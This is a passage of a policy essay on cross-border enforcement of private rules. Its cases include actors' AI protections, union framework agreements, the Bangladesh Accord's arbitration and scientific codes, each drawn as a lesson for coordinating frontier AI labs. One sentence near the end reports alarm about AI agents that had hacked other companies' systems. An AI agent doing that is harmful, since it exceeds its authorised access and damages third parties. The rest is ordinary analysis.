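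Critics inside the union think the phrase is too vague to restrain the studios and point out that the union cannot strike over AI until 2030, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*. Media City Groove reported that some members thought a four-year contract was too long when AI was changing so fast. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), in SAG-AFTRA's own magazine, says that the studios proposed the extra year and that the union agreed only once they had made the offer worthwhile.

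The critics seem to be right about the balance of power. Arbitration gives the union a remedy for each breach, but a strike threatens every production at once. The contract is also weak on AI training. If a studio sells outsiders the right to train a commercial AI system on its films, it must notify the union and discuss the deal if asked, but the clause does not give the union a veto or guarantee actors a share of the money.

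### Beyond the union's own members

The American terms have influenced bargaining in Britain. The Canary (2026) reported that Equity sent representatives to the Los Angeles negotiations in April 2026. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* records that after the American vote, Equity's general secretary, Paul W. Fleming, called the deal "a clear global minimum standard" and demanded that Pact and the streaming companies match it. British producers had complained in 2002 that American terms would displace Equity's contract, but Equity was now using American terms to seek a better one.

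Equity had leverage of its own, since 99.6% of those voting in a non-binding ballot in December 2025 said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. Turnout was 75.1%. Pact's offer followed in November 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relays a Guardian report that producers would have to pay for the use of replicas, get permission for each project, and not use them during a strike where the actor's consent is required. These terms are close to the American ones. Equity had also asked for informed consent before anyone trained AI on a performance, but it told members that the offer did not explicitly include this protection.

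*Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that Equity recommended acceptance and that almost 8,000 members had until 30 November to vote. A standard can therefore spread from one country to another without one body governing both, if people in the second country have the power to insist on it.

National law limits how far unions can help one another. When SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023, it and the British union Equity told SAG-AFTRA members working under Equity contracts to keep reporting for work, because of British restrictions on trade unions.

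Neither union has much power over a producer who signs no union contract and hires none of its members. Such a producer could already make a film with unknown actors, but would struggle to sell it against one with a famous cast. If audiences come to accept synthetic performers, that disadvantage will shrink, and so will the reason to sign. The SAG-AFTRA contract slows the adoption of synthetic performers at the studios that signed it, but may also leave those studios with higher costs than their non-signatory competitors.

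An agreement between AI companies would need an equivalent of the famous actor, someone who controls something every lab needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Suppliers of advanced chips might fill this role, as might researchers who refuse to work for a lab outside the agreement. Either group could put pressure on a foreign lab that had never accepted the rule, as American actors put pressure on Canadian producers. But a lab that found another source of chips, or used AI to do the researchers' work, would have much less reason to give in.

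## What have agreements between multinationals and global unions achieved?

Agreements between multinationals and global unions have helped some workers to organise and have settled some disputes, but many have changed little outside head office. The Bangladesh Accord, a factory-safety agreement that clothing brands and unions signed in 2013, achieved much more. Independent engineers inspected the factories, brands had to stop buying from any that refused repairs, and unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. The agreement also followed a disaster that killed more than 1,100 people, so its legal terms may not be the only reason it achieved more.

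### What a company promises

Every global framework agreement includes at least the core standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. These standards allow employees to form unions and bargain collectively, and prohibit discrimination, child labour and forced labour. Many agreements add terms on pay, working hours, safety or restructuring. Since 2014 IndustriALL, the global union federation for manufacturing, mining and energy, has also asked companies to stay neutral when a union recruits their staff and to give it access to their subsidiaries.

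The French food company Danone, then called BSN, signed the first agreement with a global union in 1988. *Implementation of International Framework Agreements in multinational companies* (Zito, Cirioni and Stanzani, 2017) gives the latest reliable count, 156 agreements by the end of 2015. Companies from continental Europe had signed 132 of them, and American companies only five. The total includes some agreements that no longer apply. For example, the one that the Spanish energy company Endesa signed in 2002 was replaced by a later agreement after the Italian company Enel took Endesa over.

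*Labor's Soft Means and Hard Challenges* (Rosado Marzán, 2014) puts the number of multinationals at about 80,000, so roughly one in 500 has signed such an agreement. But the signatories tend to be large. When there were only about 110 agreements, they already covered some nine million employees, not counting suppliers' employees.

The global federation's signature can matter less than the support of a union in the company's home country. Companies tend to sign with people they have bargained with for years. The request for an agreement usually comes from a national union or a works council, an elected body that represents a company's employees. At Daimler, the works council signed the 2002 agreement on the federation's behalf. Rosado Marzán suspects that the German carmakers would make a global promise only to a party they already trusted.

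Most legal scholars doubt that a court would enforce these agreements, because the wording is often vague and the parties rarely meant them to be legally binding. One exception is Securitas, a Swedish security company, which agreed that Swedish law would govern its agreement, though it isn't clear what a Swedish court could order it to do.

### From the workplace to head office

The parent company signs the agreement, but local managers have to carry it out. The federations called these agreements "frameworks" because they expected unions and managers in each country to negotiate a second agreement, which would be legally binding there. Zito and colleagues report that very few frameworks now require a second agreement.

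Parent companies have even less control over their suppliers. All eleven agreements that Zito and colleagues studied mention subcontractors. Some only state the principle that suppliers should comply, while under others, suppliers that don't comply risk losing their contracts. In both cases, the researchers found it hard to establish whether suppliers complied.

A complaint normally starts with the local union and local managers. If they cannot settle it, a joint committee of company and union representatives takes it up. Ten of the eleven agreements provided for such a committee. The company usually writes the monitoring report because it has the staff and expertise, so the committee may have to rely on the company's account of its own conduct.

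A dispute at a furniture factory in Danville, Virginia, shows how the process can work. The factory belonged to Ikea, which had signed an agreement with the global federation for building and wood workers. Rosado Marzán's *Organizing with International Framework Agreements* reports that the American machinists' union accused the factory's managers of opposing its organising drive despite this agreement. The union complained to the federation and to Ikea. Swedish newspapers took up the story, and one commentator called for strikes at Ikea in Sweden. The company dropped its campaign against the union, and in July 2011, 221 of the factory's roughly 312 workers voted for the union.

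Rosado Marzán thinks the agreement helped because it got the Swedes involved. The machinists' union remained sceptical, which is understandable given that it had needed a public campaign in two countries to get what Ikea had already promised.

### What happened to security guards and car workers

Rosado Marzán studied whether a company's promise not to oppose unions helps American workers to form one. He found that the gains in union organisation ranged from "nonexistent to very modest". In 2012 he interviewed people responsible for the agreements at two security companies, Securitas and G4S, and two carmakers, Volkswagen and Daimler. Most interviewees represented unions or works councils. He called the study exploratory, and Securitas, Daimler's management and the American car workers' union, the UAW, either declined to take part or did not reply.

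The security companies kept their promises. The American labour board cannot legally certify a union to represent guards if the union also represents other workers, as the service workers' union SEIU does. The SEIU can therefore represent guards only if their employer agrees. Both companies agreed, even though G4S had previously fought unions hard. The agreements thus gave these guards access to a union that the law did not require their employers to recognise.

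About 10,000 guards may have joined the union with the agreements' help, some 8,000 of them at Securitas in Chicago. Rosado Marzán estimates that these guards made up a little under 9% of the American workforce of Securitas and G4S. The true share was probably lower, because he assumes that only half of G4S's North American staff worked in the United States.

The main obstacle was competition, because a building's owner can easily replace a security company that pays union wages with one that does not. A Swedish union official recalled the head of Securitas saying that if his company alone accepted new terms, "we will be driven out of the market". The unions promised to organise Securitas's rivals as well, and one of them, G4S, signed an agreement in 2008. But the SEIU represented about 40,000 of the 1.1 million guards in the United States. Frontier labs face the same problem, though each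 has fewer rivals to persuade.

The carmakers' agreements achieved less. Neither Daimler's plant in Alabama nor Volkswagen's in Tennessee had a union when Rosado Marzán did his interviews. Volkswagen stayed neutral in a vote in February 2014, but the workers rejected the UAW by 712 to 626. Rosado Marzán had already pointed to hostile local politics and to Volkswagen's pay for new workers, which was higher than that of those at the unionised American carmakers.

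Later events at the Tennessee plant also show how little a federation can do to punish a company. When Volkswagen refused to bargain with a group of skilled workers who had voted for the UAW, IndustriALL suspended the agreement in January 2019. The plant's workers voted the union in by a wide margin in April 2024, ten years after rejecting it.

### Why so many agreements go unused

Larger studies have also found that companies often fail to put their agreements into practice. Sydow, Fichter and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation of Global Framework Agreements*, report "extensive deficits". Zito and colleagues found that people outside the main headquarters often knew little about the agreements. Several union-linked research institutes ran their project with European Union funding. The finding carries some weight because one might expect union-linked researchers to judge the agreements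 generously.

Local managers have little reason to apply these agreements voluntarily. They are responsible for their own plant's costs and may see a promise made abroad as head office's business. Helfen, Schüßler and Stevis (2016), in *Translating European Labor Relations Practices to the United States*, interviewed a manager at the American subsidiary of a German rubber company. The manager replied "The answer is no" when asked, in effect, whether the subsidiary was adopting European policies.

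Helfen and colleagues compared that company with three others that had signed agreements: two construction companies, one German and one Swedish, and a Swedish paper company. The Swedish unions negotiated stronger agreements and worked with American unions to enforce them. Managers at the German companies treated the agreements as part of their existing social responsibility policies and limited the global federations' involvement.

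The researchers attribute the difference to how each country represents its workers. In Sweden, unions represent workers at every level, from the shop floor to the board. In Germany, unions share the job with works councils, which must by law consider the company's interests as well as the employees'. Four companies are too few to prove this, but the difference between the countries can't be explained by industry, because the study included one construction company and one manufacturer from each.

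Rosado Marzán found a similar pattern at the German carmakers. German officials told him that the UAW had wanted Daimler to recognise it without an election once a majority of workers had signed union cards. The German unions and works councils sided with the company, saying that the agreement promised only neutrality. American workers were relying on a promise whose meaning others had decided, and he notes elsewhere that the home-country bodies are sometimes the real parties to these agreements.

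The complaints process also depends on someone at the workplace to start it. If workers have no union, or their union has never heard of the agreement, head office may never learn of a breach. An agreement is therefore likely to help least where workers have least protection. The condition for cooperation depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, and both are low here. A company that is caught usually risks only embarrassment and a dispute with its unions at home.

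For *Global Framework Agreements*, Avelar Pereira (2021) interviewed people in Cambodia with experience of the agreements that IndustriALL had signed with the clothing companies H&M and Inditex. The interviewees had used the agreements, sometimes outside the formal procedures, with mixed results. The interviews also revealed distrust between the parties to the agreements and poor communication about their terms.

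IndustriALL gives a more positive account of its own work. Its *When local struggles go global* describes a dispute at Siemens in India that had lasted for years until the federation and the German metalworkers' union raised it with the company's global management. At a Romanian factory that supplied Inditex, the agreement helped restart talks between the union and managers. At Airbus in Tunisia, a safety complaint led to new equipment.

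These cases are plausible, but the federation negotiated the agreements and chose the examples. It concedes that some local managers ignore or undermine what their companies have signed, but calls such cases exceptions. Nobody can check that claim, because the federation does not say how many complaints it has received or how many failed. Both IndustriALL and its critics say an agreement works only when a union uses it. A South African organiser, whom Rosado Marzán quotes from another study, carried his copy of the G4S agreement "like a bible" and showed it to managers who told him to leave.

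### The case for an opinion that binds nobody

A company and a union may also honestly disagree about what they signed. In 2008 UNI, the global federation for service workers, reached an agreement with Ciett, a trade body for temporary employment agencies. The agencies promised not to supply workers to replace strikers, and UNI accepted that agency work could be good for the labour market. Four years later UNI joined the other global unions in a statement highly critical of agency work. Ciett believed UNI had gone back on its word, but UNI thought the two documents were compatible. By late 2012 a UNI official described the relationship as "neutral", and the agreement had more or less stalled.

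Rosado Marzán proposes non-binding arbitration for such disputes. A neutral expert would interpret the agreement according to ILO standards, and the parties could then decide what to do. Inditex and IndustriALL already have a similar clause that lets them ask the ILO for advice when they cannot agree on what a term means. Rosado Marzán doubts that companies would accept a court's authority, since they sign these agreements with people they trust and may not want to take orders from a stranger.

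He also works out how an arbitrator might rule. In the car industry, the German reading would probably win, because the ILO accepts elections as well as signed cards and prefers secret, impartial procedures. But where no union had majority support, the arbitrator would tell the company to bargain with a minority union for that union's members, which American employers do not normally do. In the other dispute, the arbitrator would probably tell UNI to distance itself from the unions' statement.

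The proposal suits parties who want to keep their agreement going but cannot agree on its wording. Labs that disagreed about whether a rival's testing was "adequate" might find such an opinion useful. It would help much less with a company that understood its promise but did not want the expense of keeping it. Bueno and Landau (2026), in *Enforcing Workers' Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law*, count enforcement among the hardest and most persistent problems in global labour governance. Among newer private efforts, they mention agreements that create legal obligations and send disputes to arbitration.

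### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that contained several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Auditors had visited factories there for foreign buyers but failed to prevent the disaster. In May, IndustriALL, UNI and dozens of clothing brands signed the Bangladesh Accord, and more than 200 brands eventually joined.

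A brand that signed had to disclose which Bangladeshi factories it used and help pay for the programme, with larger buyers paying more. A chief inspector, who could not work for the brands, unions or factories, sent engineers to check each building's structure, wiring and fire safety. The programme published their findings with a plan and deadlines for repairs, so workers, journalists and rival buyers could see which factories had fallen behind.

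The factory's owner was responsible for the repairs, but the brands had to agree prices and other terms that made the work affordable. If an owner refused to cooperate, the brands had to issue warnings and eventually stop buying from the factory. The owner could not turn to another signatory for orders, because the same duty applied to all of them. By 2019 the programme had barred more than 100 factories from supplying any signatory.

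Under this arrangement, the brands could withhold orders from a factory, and the unions could bring a legal claim against a brand. The threat of losing orders made 1,600 factories install fire doors. Actors under Global Rule One can put similar pressure on producers by withholding their labour, but no union in Bangladesh could have withheld enough labour to get those doors installed.

If a union accused a brand of breaking the agreement, the complaint went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and brand seats and a neutral chair supplied by the ILO. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration.

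### The two cases in The Hague

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two fashion brands. The unions alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers complete repairs by the deadlines, and had not negotiated terms that would let the suppliers afford the work. Three arbitrators heard the cases under standard United Nations rules, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered them (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018)).

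In September 2017 the arbitrators first ruled that the unions had followed the agreement's dispute procedure and allowed both claims to go ahead, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arbitrations under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2017). They also decided to keep the brands' names secret, as the law firm Freshfields reports in its commentary, *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*.

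Both brands settled before a final hearing. One settled in December 2017 on confidential terms, and the other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million. The unions described this as one of the largest payments a brand had ever made to remove dangers in its supply chain. They said the settlements would ensure repairs at more than 200 factories and provide $300,000 for a fund to support workers (LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018)). The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met all the terms, including the payment (The Independent's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018)).

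The unions got money and repairs that a framework agreement would probably not have given them. But the process took around two years, even though their agreement with the brands had set deadlines because the factories were dangerous. Since the cases were settled, there was also no ruling on how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable. Secrecy reduced the damage to the brands' reputations, though it may have made them more willing to settle. The New York diamond dealers similarly kept disputes quiet if the loser paid promptly.

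### How an award crosses a border

The unions could threaten to enforce arbitration awards against brands in many countries because of the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states. Courts in those states must generally treat foreign arbitration awards as binding and enforce them. The Bangladesh Accord stated that the treaty would govern its awards where applicable, and that a union could enforce them in the brand's home country.

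If arbitrators had ordered a Swedish brand to pay for repairs and it had refused, the unions could have taken the award and the arbitration agreement to a Swedish court and asked it to collect the money. The court would not have reviewed whether the arbitrators got the facts or the law right. It could have refused only on limited grounds, such as the brand showing that it never validly agreed to arbitrate, that it had no proper chance to present its case, or that the arbitrators decided something outside their authority. A court may also refuse if enforcement would violate its country's public policy.

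No treaty with as many members requires countries to enforce each other's ordinary court judgments, so a company that wins a lawsuit in one country may have to sue again in another. Arbitration therefore suits private cross-border rules unusually well. The United States and China both belong to the convention, which would matter for an agreement between labs in those countries.

The treaty has limits. A state can restrict enforcement to disputes that are commercial under its own law, and lawyers have worried that a court might not treat a factory safety claim as commercial. Courts also find it easier to collect money than to supervise years of repairs. Most importantly, arbitration requires consent, so an award cannot bind a company that never agreed to arbitrate. Both brands in the Hague cases settled, so the unions never had to seek enforcement under the treaty.

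### Did the binding terms make the difference?

By late 2018, the Bangladesh Accord reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards its engineers found in their first inspections. A much smaller share of factories had completed every repair, and some expensive work, such as installing fire alarm systems, was behind schedule. Still, this was a large improvement in a country where earlier audits had achieved little, and the arbitration clause may explain it.

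The timing suggests that the disaster mattered at least as much. Before Rana Plaza collapsed, unions already had a workable text for a binding safety agreement in Bangladesh and had been asking brands to sign it. By the end of 2012 only two had done so, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo, which was too few for the agreement to take effect. The collapse killed more than a thousand people, and dozens of brands signed an agreement within weeks, while newspapers were printing pictures of the ruins and the brands' labels were being found in the rubble.

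Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to join the Bangladesh Accord, partly because they feared legal liability. In July 2013 they founded a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published results and cut off owners who would not make repairs. But unions did not sign its agreement and could not take its members to arbitration. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

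On those figures, a union's power to sue made no visible difference to repairs, but the comparison has limits. Each programme counted its own repairs, and the percentages count a missing exit sign the same as a failing column. Hundreds of factories supplied members of both programmes, so the Alliance benefited from work that the Bangladesh Accord had demanded. The Alliance's members also knew that campaigners would compare them with their European competitors, so the Alliance might have done less if it had been the only programme.

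Both programmes had concentrated buying power. Clothing makes up most of Bangladesh's exports, and a factory that lost the large Western brands had few other customers as large. The Bangladeshi government ran a third programme for export factories that supplied neither programme's brands, and repairs there went much more slowly. Those factories were often smaller and poorer, which explains some of the delay, but they also had no large buyer threatening to leave. Inspections backed by the threat of lost orders therefore seem to have done the most to get factories repaired.

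The binding terms probably affected the brands more than the factories. A brand loses nothing by telling a supplier to install a sprinkler system, but it loses money if it has to help pay for it. The settlements in The Hague dealt with this duty to help pay. Inditex offers a rough comparison, because it promised to uphold labour standards throughout its supply chain in a 2007 framework agreement and later signed the Bangladesh Accord, which gave it specific duties, deadlines and outside inspectors. The effect of arbitration is hard to separate from the effect of the Accord's other terms, but a right to bring a claim is of little use unless the duties are clear enough to argue about.

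### The successor

The Bangladesh Accord also needed the host country to let it operate. After a factory owner sued, Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its office there, and the programme survived only by negotiating a handover. In June 2020 a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions. Some campaigners thought this gave the owners too much influence, while others had long complained that unions and companies from rich countries set the terms.

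The brands and unions then made a new agreement, the International Accord, which kept binding arbitration and could extend to other countries. It took effect in September 2021 with 77 signatories, as the Sourcing Journal report *World's Biggest Brands Back International Accord for Worker Safety* noted at the time. Its programme in Pakistan started in January 2023. By September 2026 the agreement had 300 signatories with headquarters in 26 countries, according to the International Accord (2026). The signatories bought about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers.

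Those numbers suggest that binding terms do not necessarily drive companies away, even 13 years after the disaster that first led them to join. But joining now costs less, because the most serious repairs in Bangladesh are finished and a brand that signs today benefits from inspections that others paid for. Many brands also face pressure from customers and investors to show that they check their suppliers, and membership is a convenient way to do so.

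Some companies still decline to sign these agreements. When the Pakistan Accord came up for renewal at the start of 2026, more than 100 brands signed again, but four that buy from Pakistani factories, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they did not intend to. IndustriALL called their refusal "completely unacceptable". It can campaign against them, but it cannot take them to arbitration under the renewed agreement because they have not signed it.

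## Can a professional code bind AI researchers across borders?

A professional code can bind people in many countries if those who grant something they need, such as a licence, funding or publication in a journal, require them to follow it. Doctors and biologists depend on several such gatekeepers. AI researchers also have codes of ethics, but a frontier lab can hire them and use their work without outside approval.

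### How a medical text became a worldwide rule

A doctor in the United States needs a licence from a state medical board, which can investigate complaints and take the licence away. But a doctor who loses a licence in one country can sometimes go on practising in another. A worldwide code therefore needs either regulators that apply it in every country or gatekeepers that doctors everywhere have to deal with.

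The Declaration of Helsinki has some of each. The World Medical Association, a private confederation of national medical associations, adopted it in 1964 to govern research on human subjects. The earlier Nuremberg Code of 1947 came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. According to *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*, the association wanted to correct the code's shortcomings, particularly on research by physicians on patients. Under the Declaration, researchers must obtain informed consent, submit their plans to outside ethical review and register clinical trials in a public database.

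No treaty makes the Declaration binding, but the medical codes of ethics in Germany, Poland and Russia include it. *Normative framework of informed consent in clinical research*, which compares the three countries, concludes that this makes it binding on medical researchers there. The countries still differ on matters the Declaration does not explicitly cover, such as how much information participants must receive.

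Many journals apply the Declaration across borders by publishing biomedical research only if its authors state that they followed it. *Ethical requirements for musculoskeletal research involving human subjects* points out that authors make this statement on their own responsibility, so editors mostly have to trust them. Registration is easier to check. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and between May and October of that year the number of trials on the main American register rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000. The editors had no authority over those researchers, who simply wanted to publish.

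Gatekeepers can also stop requiring a code. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration stopped requiring foreign drug trials to follow the Declaration, and the World Medical Association could not prevent this. The agency substituted a standard that regulators and drug companies had developed together.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory. The signatories could not punish anyone who ran the experiments anyway, but as far as anyone knows, nobody did. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists,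 met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

Several things made this easier than it sounds. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another, so a secret experiment would have been hard to hide or publish. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and were giving up their own experiments. The wait was short, and hardly any biotechnology industry existed to profit from cheating.

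The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Britain went further in 1978 and made it a legal duty to notify the authorities of such work.

Some scientists broke the NIH's rules as the potential rewards grew. In early 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy with recombinant DNA, without his university's approval. He lost NIH grants as a result, even though the experiment had taken place outside the United States.

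But the guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although most said they would comply. Frontier labs are in the same position, since they get their money from investors and customers.

### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. He had edited them when the girls were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit of scientists had said that doing this would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese health ministry rules also forbade it, but carried no criminal penalty.

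Scientific bodies could do little after the births. The organisers of a second summit, which opened in Hong Kong that week, condemned the work. *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an article by He and his colleagues that proposed ethical principles for editing embryos, because they had not disclosed their own work editing embryos. His university, a public one, dismissed him.

Only the Chinese state could imprison He or use legal powers to investigate him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues, sentencing He to three years and fining him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, so the prosecutors relied on medicine's oldest control over who may practise. The government barred He from reproductive medicine for life, and in 2021 a new criminal law made it an offence to implant an edited human embryo.

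Ethics review and other scientists had already failed to stop He. The court found that the group had forged ethics-review papers. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some had privately urged He to stop, but they did not alert the public or the authorities and had no obvious body to tell.

Nearly everyone in the field accepted both norms. But the moratorium covered only a few laboratories for seven months, while by 2018 thousands of laboratories had the tools to edit an embryo, and it took only one to break the norm. Frontier AI is closer to the moratorium in the number of organisations involved, but much more money is at stake.

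### What the computing code does

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. Under ACM's *Code of Ethics Enforcement Procedures*, anyone accusing a member of a breach should normally complain within 180 days. In order of severity, ACM can send the member a letter of admonishment, ban them from attending its conferences or publishing in its journals, or expel them. If a case reaches the full governing council, three quarters of the council's members must agree.

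The society used these powers in June 2021, when it expelled Tao Li, a professor at the University of Florida, and banned him from publishing with it until 2036. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Li shared reviewers' names with a student whose paper was under review and had the student write comments that two reviewers posted as their own.

A fifteen-year publishing ban is serious for an academic, but an engineer at a frontier lab doesn't have to belong to the ACM or publish anything. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, are separate from the ACM and could set their own conditions, but these would not apply to a lab's best methods if the lab keeps them secret.

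One experiment found no evidence that a code works through conscience. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, reports how 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 ethical dilemmas. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

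One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment measured stated intentions. With around fifty professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 25 percentage points, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have found an effect. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the comparison tested what the code's text adds to a general reminder. Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

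A later and much larger experiment tested oaths, a related tool. The management summary of *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths* describes an online game in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States were tempted to evade taxes. About half of the 21 oaths tested raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The ACM experiment could not have detected an effect of that size, which would also be weak protection when a company's lead depends on the decision.

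The result was more encouraging among the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, none of whom would have written the cheating software. Knowing about the case may have influenced them, but students who follow such news may also be more careful to begin with.

### Staff who speak up, and staff who leave

AI researchers could put pressure on their employers without a code if enough of them acted together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back as chief executive within days. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They used it to bring Altman back, so staff pressure does not necessarily favour caution.

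The largest recent effort on safety is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July. It had 1,171 signatures soon after publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not promise to refuse any work. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary.

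The signatories also included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the statement was not a revolt against company leadership. It was probably useful mainly for what rivals learned about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A lab has slightly less reason to doubt its rivals when their senior researchers have publicly said the same thing. But none of the first twenty people listed works for a Chinese lab.

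In another 2026 letter, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a note reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Others had left labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

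Three days later Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thought competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month.

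Within about a week of Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The timing suggests that one resignation can draw a response that a thousand signatures did not, though the resignation may have hastened Amodei's proposals for pacing more than it caused them. He had already signed the July statement, and alarm was growing about AI agents that had hacked other companies' systems.

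### Should safety-minded researchers leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks a professional code can bind AI researchers across borders. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), he argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that America must win the race against China, and each American company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He also quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and decided to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

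Bengio can offer them a place at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is openly recruiting as well as giving moral advice.

He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", since people inside a lab have far more information and resources than the public. Some safety research requires access to unreleased models. Employees can also notice broken promises that no outsider would see. And a lab can replace anyone who leaves, perhaps with somebody who worries less. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when the people who care most about an organisation's quality leave first, those who remain complain less effectively. If a lab lost its thousand most cautious employees, it would be unlikely to receive another letter like the one in July.

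Whether a researcher should leave or stay probably depends on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable and would be hard to replace slows the lab down by leaving. Someone who checks the lab's safety claims may do more good by staying, if they would speak up. A joint threat to leave if the lab crossed a stated line could achieve more than either, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, but nobody has organised one around safety. Such a threat would also be riskier for some staff than others, because foreign staff on the usual American work visa have about 60 days to find another employer after leaving a job.

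### What a profession would need

AI researchers don't need a licence to train models, so there is no register on which a lab could check whether a job applicant had broken the rules elsewhere. SAG-AFTRA can fine an actor who breaches Global Rule One, but no disciplinary body can hear a complaint against an AI researcher who belongs to no professional society. There is also little agreement on what a code should forbid. The signatories in July wanted the option to slow down, but that leaves open which experiments a researcher must refuse.

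The biggest difficulty is that an AI researcher's employer may benefit when the researcher breaks the code. He Jiankui's university had good reason to dismiss him when the scandal broke. A frontier lab has much less reason to dismiss an engineer whose breach helped it overtake a rival, because the code is meant to restrain the lab itself. The pressure to enforce the code would have to come from an outside gatekeeper, and scientists are now asking governments to create one. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

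Staff can still withhold their work, but AI is weakening that threat. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A lab loses less from a walkout when its models can do more of the research. For a time, the few people who direct the automated research might become harder to replace, and so more powerful. But a lab that needs only a few dozen such people can choose them for loyalty and pay them accordingly.

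Researchers who want a lasting rule would therefore do better to bargain for one while labs still depend on large numbers of them. Berg and his colleagues had a similarly brief advantage when a handful of laboratories controlled the technique and few companies wanted it. Within two years, the NIH had made their request a condition of funding.

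## When does an industry police itself well?

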